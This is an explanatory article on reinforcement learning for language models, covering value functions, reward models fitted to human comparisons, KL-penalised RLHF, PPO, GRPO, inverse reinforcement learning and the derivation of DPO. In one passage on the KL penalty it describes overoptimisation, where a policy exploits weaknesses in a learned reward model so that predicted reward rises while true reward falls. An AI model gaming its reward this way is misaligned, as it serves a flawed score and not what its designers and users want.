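# Learning to Predict Reward or Value Before Optimising a Policy in Reinforcement Learning

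## Prediction and control in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts in an environment, receives numerical scores for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Engineers have used it to play backgammon and Go, to steer robots and, more recently, to train large language models that have already learned to continue text. In every such project, they must decide how much the program should learn to predict before it changes its behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether it should first learn to estimate how good outcomes are and then train its behaviour against that estimate, or adjust its behaviour directly from the data.

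Most of the terms, and the example of a person driving home from work, come from the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). The *state* is whatever the driver knows that bears on the rest of the trip, such as the place on the road, the time and the weather. An *action* is a choice the driver can make there, such as leaving the highway or staying on it. The *policy*, π, is the rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. A driver who takes the exit on four evenings out of five has π(exit | junction) = 0.8. After each stretch of road, the driver receives a *reward*, a single number that scores only that stretch. For a driver who wants to be home soon, the natural choice is minus the number of minutes the stretch took.

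The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment t onward:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.86 for a program that takes 15 steps and 0.84 for one that takes 17, which mildly favours finishing sooner. Trips home end on their own, so γ can be 1, and a 43-minute drive has a return of −43.

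A *value function* is a prediction of the return, and it comes in two forms:

Vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen. V is the expected return from state s if the driver follows policy π. Q is the expected return if the driver takes action a first, even if it is not the most likely action under π, and follows π afterwards. A low reward can go with a high value, as when a slow back road adds minutes at first but comes out beyond the traffic jam. The *advantage* of an action is Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s). If the rest of the drive from the junction averages 20 minutes under the driver's usual habits and 17 minutes when the driver takes the exit, the exit has an advantage of +3.

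### Evaluating a policy and improving it

Sutton and Barto divide reinforcement learning into *prediction*, which means estimating the value function of a fixed policy, and *control*, which means finding a better policy. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) had already argued for studying prediction apart from any goal, and for arbitrary events such as rain on Saturday or a win at chess. Earlier programs, such as Samuel's checkers player, learned to predict only as part of a larger system that also chose moves.

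The drive home shows what prediction involves. These are the driver's estimates on one wet Friday, as Sutton and Barto give them:

| Situation | Minutes so far | Predicted minutes to go | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Secondary road, behind a truck | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 | 43 |
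| Home | 43 | 0 | 43 |

When leaving the highway, the driver expected the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes, but it took 23. One way to learn from this is to wait for the outcome and then correct the estimate by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is one half, the estimate for that exit rises by four minutes. Temporal-difference learning, Sutton's subject, instead uses the difference between successive predictions, so it can update the estimate before the trip ends. Ten minutes after the exit, the driver is behind a truck and expects to need ten more minutes, for a total of 20. The estimate for the exit can then move from 15 towards 20.

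Prediction alone does not change the driver's route. Control begins when the driver uses what they have learned to choose differently, for instance by favouring actions with a positive advantage. Many classical methods alternate between evaluating the current policy and improving it (policy iteration is the standard form). Control can also work without prediction. Sutton and Barto describe evolutionary methods that run many policies, keep those that earned the most reward, vary them at random and repeat, without estimating values.

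A policy's *regret* is how much less reward it earns, on average, than a comparison policy. Murphy leaves the choice of comparison policy open, but it is usually the best policy available, so that regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π), where J is the average return and π* is the best policy. If the best route home averages 35 minutes and the routes a driver usually takes average 43, the driver's regret is eight minutes. A driver who predicts travel times perfectly can still have a large regret.

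### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the standard way to express this process in the terms above. The state is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token added at the end, so the current state and action fully determine it. The reward is zero until the model produces the token that ends the answer, when the complete answer receives a score.

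*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model's policy is the probability distribution over the next token, which the model already computes, so no separate policy has to be built. The vocabulary contains about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Because answers are finite, rewards don't need to be discounted.

A model may make thousands of choices before receiving a single reward at the end, and a value function could help judge them individually. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines the value of a partly written answer as the expected final reward from that point on. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a half-written proof that the model would complete correctly in six attempts out of ten has a value of 0.6. A step that lowers the value to 0.2 was probably a mistake, even though no reward has arrived yet.

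In the traffic example, a clock measures the minutes, and the textbook accordingly treats reward as something the environment supplies and value as hard to estimate. The helpfulness of an answer can't be measured so directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore describes text generation as a decision process with its reward missing, so designers have to construct one from data. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by running a test suite on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. Such a reward is called *verifiable*. For other tasks, designers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts human or other judgements of an answer. It approximates the *true reward*, which is what the designers actually want to measure.

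A reward model and a value model are easy to confuse because both are networks that output a number for a piece of text. The reward model scores a finished answer, and the score does not depend on who or what wrote it. The value model predicts the score an unfinished answer will get if the current policy completes it, so its correct output changes whenever the policy changes.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

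People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. In this pairwise form, the example shows only which answer won, not how good either was.

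The Bradley–Terry formula turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the model means choosing its weights so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, that is, maximising the average of

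log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

over all the comparisons. If an untrained reward model scored the Zuma answer one point above the Ramaphosa answer, it would give the annotator's actual choice a probability of only 27%, and training would push the two scores the other way. In practice developers start from a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in one that produces a single number.

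The data can show only differences in reward, because adding 100 to every answer's score leaves the formula's predicted choices unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. The basic formula also uses the same hidden scale for all annotators, although Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

### The KL-penalised objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest predicted reward. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may then drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so that predicted reward goes on rising while true reward falls (*overoptimisation*). Standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is to charge the policy for the distance it travels. The objective is to maximise

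E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the prompts x come from a training set and the policy π writes the answers y. The *reference policy* π_ref is the starting point, typically the language model after supervised training on example answers written by people. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part.

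*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) subtracts the same penalty from the reward at the final token. Suppose training has made an answer eight times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.21 points of reward. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference policy to raise its score from the reward model.

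The *two-stage method* fits a reward model to preference comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise the predicted reward. A *direct method*, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### PPO and GRPO

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses one of two algorithms. Both generate answers, score them, and raise or lower each token's probability in proportion to an estimated advantage. They differ in how they estimate the advantage.

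Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a value model, or *critic*, alongside the policy. At each token, it combines the rewards that followed with the critic's predictions to estimate how much better things went than expected, so different tokens in one answer can receive different credit. It also limits the size of each update by giving no further gain once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the drawback is the need for a second network, usually comparable in size to the policy.

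Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and uses the group's average score as the expectation. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the estimate for answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.25. Before division by the standard deviation, the correct answer's advantage is 0.75 and each of the others' is -0.25. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether or not it belongs to a useful step, and a group in which all the scores are equal provides no training signal. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek obtained strong reasoning from its R1 model with GRPO, though good results from newer critic-based methods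 have since revived interest in critics.

Whatever the algorithm, the data come from a particular policy, and the policy being trained may behave differently. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data include the behaviour that the optimised policy will produce. For example, a driver who has only ever taken the highway cannot work out from those trips how long the back road takes. According to Han and Hu, learning about one policy from another's answers requires, at minimum, that any answer the new policy might give had some chance of appearing under the old one.

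That condition is weak, since even a tiny probability satisfies it. Han and Hu also observe that small differences per token multiply over the length of a text. If a new policy makes each token of a thousand-token answer just 1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more probable. An answer that hardly ever appeared in the data can therefore become typical of the trained policy, and a reward model fitted to that data then has to score a kind of text it was rarely trained on.

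### Four views on what to learn first

Researchers disagree about what, if anything, a system should learn to predict before optimising its policy. Some would first fit a reward model to human judgements, then train the policy against that model. Supporters of direct optimisation would fit the policy directly to comparisons or demonstrations, leaving the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities. A third approach, rooted in classical control, is to learn a value function first and use its predictions of future return to guide the choice of actions. Others would restrict reinforcement learning to rewards that a rule or program can check, and use no learned reward model.

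## The case for learning the reward first

Suppose an engineer has recordings of a driver's trips home and wants a program that can make the same trip. The program could copy what the driver did at each junction, or it could infer the driver's goal and find its own way to achieve it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. This is called *inverse* reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour.

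Their reason for doing this is still the core of the reward-first view. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The driver's policy has to give a choice for every junction, hour and kind of weather, while the reward is minus one per minute. The reward still applies in another city, where the policy is useless, and it still ranks the remaining routes if a road closes.

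Economists had encountered the same issue earlier. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects it to the Lucas critique of 1976, which holds that people's decision rules shift when conditions change. A model that captures only past choices will mispredict choices under new conditions, so a forecaster needs to know the rewards behind people's choices.

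### Copying a policy and retraining on a reward

The simplest way to copy demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which adjusts a policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. It needs no reward and no practice in the environment. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* points out that a learner with only the demonstrations cannot find out what other actions would have led to. It may therefore never do better than the demonstrations.

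*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) tested whether a learned reward transfers better than a copied policy. Its method, AIRL, alternates between training two networks. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy learns to make its steps harder to distinguish from the expert's. One term inside the discriminator depends only on the current state, and after training this term serves as the reward.

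In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go around a wall on the left, but for the test the experimenters moved the wall so that only the right side was open. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then disabled and shrank its two front legs. They used the learned reward to train a new policy in each changed environment. For comparison, they took a policy from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies an expert well but yields no usable reward, and ran it in the changed environment as it stood. Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

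| Approach | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy (GAIL) | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the learned reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the learned reward worked almost as well as the true one. The ant turned around and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, while the copied policy did not move forwards. The ant still scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

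The comparison is uneven in one way, because the reward learner, unlike the copied policy, could practise in the new environment. Supporters of the reward-first view would reply that GAIL leaves no reward to practise with. When the environment stayed the same, AIRL's advantage mostly disappeared. AIRL scored 1,239 to GAIL's 1,359 on the undamaged ant, and 1,840 to GAIL's 1,643 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The experts in all these tests were programs trained on the true reward, so their demonstrations were better than people's often are.

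Not every learned reward transfers this well. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that leading inverse reinforcement learning methods produce rewards that overfit the demonstrations and give poor guidance in states the demonstrations did not cover.

### The training loop of Christiano and colleagues

Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task. Few people could steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman body through a backflip, but almost anyone can recognise one (how general this gap between producing and judging is remains a separate question). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore learned the reward from comparisons. Their program repeats four steps:

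1. The policy, which is random at first, acts in the environment, and the program cuts short clips out of its behaviour. Each clip lasts one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips side by side and picks the better one, marks them as equally good, or declines to compare them. To choose the pairs, the program runs several reward models (usually three) on many candidate pairs and selects those on which the models disagree most.
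3. The program fits the reward models to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the average predicted reward of the models. The improved policy then produces new clips.

In practice the steps run at the same time, with clips, comparisons and updated reward models passing between them. Requests for comparisons become less frequent but continue throughout training, because a reward model trained only on early clips performed poorly.

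The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry formula and takes a clip's reward to be the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. The person judges whole clips, but the model assigns a reward to every step, which gives the policy frequent feedback. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If one clip's reward is one point higher than the other's, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is then 71% instead of 73%, and no difference in reward can raise that chance above 95%. Without this allowance, a single careless answer about two very different clips could distort the reward badly.

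They tested the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games, hiding the true reward from the program and using it to measure the result. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

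The Atari games were harder. The program received 5,500 human comparisons per game and learned substantially on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, the program trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. A program that explores at random seldom overtakes another car and so earns few points, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

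A contractor needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright. After another 800, Half-Cheetah could move forward on one leg. The researchers supplied the feedback for these two behaviours themselves, and each result with human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run. The figures are therefore better evidence that the method can work than of how reliably it works.

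### Scoring behaviour that nobody labelled

The main practical argument for a reward model is that it extends a small number of human judgements to far more play than people could judge themselves. At one or two seconds a clip, 5,500 pairs of clips contain between three and six hours of play, while learning an Atari game well takes thousands of hours. A reward model can score every step of that play. Christiano and colleagues estimate that this cut the human effort by a factor of about a thousand.

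With language models, the same argument applies to new answers and new prompts. DPO trains the policy only on the answers that people compared. A two-stage method can instead have the current policy generate new answers to the same prompts and use the reward model to score them. It can also use prompts that have no comparisons. Such prompts are easy to collect, and one public collection has a million from real users.

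In *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Li, Xu and Yu (2023) measured how much this helps using contextual bandits, simple decision problems in which a program sees one situation, takes one action and receives one reward, much as a language model receives a prompt and gives an answer. All the methods learned from the same comparisons. The linear problems had four possible actions and 20 comparisons, and the neural-network problem had ten actions, 50 comparisons and situations described by 50 numbers. When the reward-model method used extra unlabelled situations, it had ten times as many of them as comparisons. The table gives the average regret, so lower is better.

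| Problem | DPO | Reward model, labelled situations only | Reward model, extra unlabelled situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy and reward model use the same features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, policy and reward model use different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The reward-model methods performed better every time, although in the linear problems the reward model matched only 60% to 80% of its training comparisons. Most of the gain in those problems came from considering new actions in the old situations. In the neural-network problem, the unlabelled situations mattered more. Using twice as many of them as comparisons reduced regret to 0.197, and using ten times as many reduced it only slightly further.

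Li and colleagues explain the pattern by separating three sources of error. Let ε_r be the largest error in the learned reward, ε_s the error from judging a policy on a limited sample of situations, and ε_a the error from considering only a few actions in each. Without a KL penalty, they prove these limits:

regret of the reward-model method ≤ 2ε_r + 2ε_s

regret of the direct method ≤ 2ε_r + 2ε_s + 2ε_a

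The reward-model method avoids ε_a because the reward model can score any action, and using unlabelled situations reduces ε_s. Both limits are worst cases, so they do not prove that the direct method must do worse. Unlabelled data also do not reduce ε_r. In these small problems, the comparisons came from a policy that chose every action equally often, so they covered the actions well. A reward model for language has to score long texts that may be quite unlike anything in its training data, and there ε_r could outweigh the other two.

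### Reusing and inspecting a reward model

A separate reward model can serve more than one training run. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "reusable scalar evaluator" and uses it without the usual reinforcement learning step. The method takes several candidate answers to a prompt, multiplies the policy's probability for each by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescales the results to add up to 1, and trains the policy towards them. The developer can change how the policy learns without collecting new comparisons. In a small test, the resulting policy ranked 56.0% of unseen answer pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 50% for guessing. The only candidates in that test were the two answers in each labelled pair, so it did not show whether the reward model can judge new ones. A reward model that worked for one policy may also fail when a different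 policy trains against it.

Developers can also examine a reward model before they train anything on it. For the maze, Fu, Luo and Levine drew the learned reward as a map on their project page. The map shows that the reward depends on the goal and hardly at all on the route around the old wall, which suggests that it will still work if the walls change. Christiano and colleagues set aside more than a third of the comparisons for each reward model and checked its predictions on them. The reward from a network that scores text can't be drawn as a map like this, so developers rely on checking its predictions, which tests only the examples they think to include.

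### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The main objection is that behaviour may not reveal the reward. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a central difficulty from the start.

A driver at a junction can get home in 17 minutes by taking the exit or in 32 by staying on the highway, and always takes the exit. A reward of minus the number of minutes explains this, and so does a reward of 0 for taking the exit and −15 for staying on the highway. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every choice is then optimal. If roadworks lengthen the exit route to 40 minutes, the highway correctly becomes the better choice under the reward based on minutes. The exit remains the better choice under the 0 and −15 reward, because that reward encodes the driver's old policy and doesn't depend on travel time.

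Cao and colleagues measure the gap between a policy and a reward function by counting the numbers in each. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function contains n × k numbers. A policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Even if an observer knows every probability exactly, n numbers remain undetermined. With 16 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 64 unknowns and 48 known quantities. Cao and colleagues also prove that the missing information is the value function. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the policy. The proof assumes an expert who earns a bonus for varying its actions and therefore sometimes takes each one. An observer learns even less from an expert who always takes the single best action.

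Another way to see the ambiguity is *reward shaping*. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same if one adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Whatever the program gains on entering a state, it pays back on leaving. The reward of 0 and −15 is a shaped version of the reward in minutes, with the optimal value function as Φ. The trouble comes when the learned reward attaches the extra term to an action, because the term then assumes that the action still leads where it used to.

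Fu and colleagues saw this happen. When they let the learned reward depend on the action as well as the state, new policies trained on it scored −31.2 in the altered maze, slightly worse than the copied policy, and −41.4 with the damaged ant. They got good results only when the reward depended on the state alone.

### Replies to the objection

In many applications the ambiguity does no harm. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that a designer who wants an optimal policy needs only some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They find that most kinds of data are good enough for this if the environment does not change. This answers the objection only for a fixed environment, and one of the main arguments for learning a reward was that the environment might change.

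A designer who does expect the dynamics to change can restrict the reward to depend only on the state, as Fu and colleagues did. They proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the states of the environment are sufficiently connected, then a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour will also give the right behaviour under any other dynamics. The restriction lowers performance when it does not suit the task. On the unchanged Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, less than half the unrestricted version's 1,840.

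Observing the same goal in more than one environment also helps. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount rates, determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for a pair of environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the theory to learning from a limited number of demonstrations. Two experts in sufficiently different environments are enough for the reward to transfer anywhere, and a single expert can be enough for small changes in the environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that an experimenter can sometimes vary the environment,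 by asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain or by rebuilding the maze a mouse runs. In the junction example, watching the driver during the roadworks would rule out the reward of 0 and −15.

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Suppose the exit leads to a clear road half the time and a traffic jam the other half. Demonstrations can at best determine the average reward for taking it. An average of −17 could come from −17 in both cases, or from +83 for the clear road and −117 for the jam. In a town where the exit always leads to a jam, those two reward functions differ by 100 points. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave the learned reward almost unconstrained in a new environment, even if the two environments differ fairly little. A person who compares a clip of the clear road with a clip of the jam would resolve the ambiguity directly.

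They also prove that unlimited comparisons between clips of any length determine the reward of every possible step, provided that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. This depends on people making mistakes, because how often they prefer one clip to another shows how far apart the two rewards are. The choices of someone who never errs show only which clip is better, which isn't enough to decide whether a gamble is worth taking. Real datasets don't meet these conditions. In language-model training, annotators compare whole answers, usually a few times at most, and their errors may not follow the formula.

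The replies all assume that the researcher knows how people's choices relate to what they want. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider this assumption false in practice and think the error cannot be fully corrected. For example, most algorithms treat people as indifferent to risk, but people often are not. A driver may avoid a road that is faster on average because it is sometimes blocked for an hour, and an algorithm that does not account for caution would infer that the driver dislikes the road itself. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Learning the model of behaviour together with the reward does not solve the problem, because earlier theoretical work found that a learner that favours simple explanations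 can then settle on degenerate ones.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. The inferred reward has to match the expert's real intentions if the aim is to find out what people want, but Skalse and Abate note that it doesn't have to if a developer only wants a program that imitates the expert well.

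## The case for optimising the policy directly

Supporters of direct optimisation doubt that the reward is worth learning, because a developer who only wants a program that behaves well has no use for it once training is over. If the data show which behaviour people prefer, an algorithm can fit the policy directly to the data and avoid the errors that a separate reward model could add.

Researchers often credit the general form of this argument to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999), he advised anyone working with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Suppose the task is to sort objects into two classes using ten measurements. A statistician could first estimate how the measurements are distributed in each class and then derive the boundary between the classes. Even if both distributions are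 bell-shaped, this means estimating 130 averages, variances and covariances. The boundary itself has 65 coefficients, and the flat boundary that Vapnik says people normally use has only ten.

A reward model has to score both good and bad answers, while a policy only has to produce good ones. This difference favours direct methods only if the reward is harder to learn than the policy. Ng and Russell believed the opposite, calling the reward the most succinct definition of a task.

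*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a second argument, based on the data processing inequality. This theorem states that processing data can never add information about whatever produced them. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons, fits a reward model and uses it to score a million new answers. The reward model learned about people's preferences only from the 10,000 comparisons, so its scores can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do, and may contain less. The inequality doesn't limit how well a learning algorithm uses the information it receives, so two-stage training may still work better in practice.

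### Imitation without a final reward

GAIL, the method that produced the copied policies in the maze and ant tests, was an early attempt to learn a policy without first learning a reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) observed that researchers often judged inverse reinforcement learning by the resulting policy. They asked why anyone should then learn a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed), especially since many algorithms had to run reinforcement learning repeatedly to find it.

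Ho and Ermon first proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy whose *occupancy measure* is close to the expert's. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. If the search for the cost function is unrestricted, the two occupancy measures match exactly.

An algorithm can therefore try to match the expert's behaviour directly. Like the later AIRL, GAIL trains the policy to produce behaviour that a discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's, and uses the discriminator's output as a temporary reward. This reward becomes less informative as the policy approaches the expert, which is why Fu and colleagues had no GAIL reward to retrain on when they moved the wall. GAIL must still run the policy in the environment and update it with a reinforcement learning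 algorithm.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They started from the two-stage method's KL-penalised objective, which is to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

This problem has an exact solution, which earlier researchers had already derived:

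π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers y

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by the normaliser Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. To check that this is the optimum, one can rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

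β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

In this example, the model can give only three answers to the question about the president of South Africa. The reference probabilities and rewards are invented, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
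| Ramaphosa | 0.30 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.68 |
| Zuma | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The products add up to Z = 3.26, and dividing each by 3.26 gives the last column. Computing this sum is infeasible for real text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Even a rough estimate of Z takes a lot of computation.

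Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

For the Ramaphosa answer, the first term is 0.5 × log(0.68 / 0.30) = 0.41 and the second is 0.5 × log(3.26) = 0.59, which add up to the reward of 1. For the Zuma answer, the terms are −0.59 and 0.59, which add up to 0.

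The normaliser is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, and in the difference the normaliser cancels:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π*(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)))

In the example, 0.41 − (−0.59) = 1, which is the difference between the original rewards, and Z has played no part.

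The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π*, and to adjust its weights until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. DPO maximises the average of

log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

This is the formula for fitting a reward model, with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the reward. This quantity, the policy's *implicit reward*, is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable.

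Suppose an annotator prefers the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 50%. After some updates, the policy gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.45 and the Zuma answer 0.30. The implicit reward is now 0.5 × log(0.45 / 0.30) = 0.20 for the Ramaphosa answer and 0.5 × log(0.30 / 0.50) = −0.26 for the Zuma answer. The difference is 0.46, so the predicted chance of the annotator's choice rises to 61%.

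Each update pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, in proportion to the probability that the formula still gives to the rejected answer being preferred. For this pair, that weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.39. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the policy can be any probability distribution, every reward function is equivalent to an implicit reward of the form β log(π / π_ref). Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Having many rewards fit the same data is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, but here any of the equivalent rewards will do because they all lead to the same policy.

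DPO is also much simpler to run. Two-stage training with PPO uses a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a critic, and the policy must keep generating new answers during training. DPO needs only the policy, the reference policy and a fixed set of comparisons. In the first tests, on models of up to six billion parameters, it did about as well as PPO or better with almost no tuning.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

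Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions, the choice between the two methods makes no difference. Their proof uses the fact that every policy is also a reward function, which scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. It assumes that the reward models available to the two-stage method are exactly these scoring functions.

The simplest theorem replaces the reference policy with a bonus for varied answers. The optimal policy for a reward r is then proportional to exp(r), so if the reward that best fits the comparisons is r = log π, the optimal policy is π. Training the policy directly, without first learning a reward, would find the same π because it searches the same functions for the best fit to the same data.

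A second theorem brings back the reference policy and shows that DPO and two-stage training return the same policy. The results depend on these assumptions:

- The reward models and the policies can express the same set of scoring functions.
- Both methods fit the same comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Every optimisation, including the reinforcement learning stage, finds its exact optimum.
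- For the theorem with a reference policy, the best-fitting policies among all conceivable ones are among those the network can represent.

The theorems hold for any number of comparisons, whatever their coverage. The first assumption is also more plausible than it sounds, because developers commonly build the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained network. Two-stage training still performed better in Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, so practice must depart from the theory in at least one way that matters.

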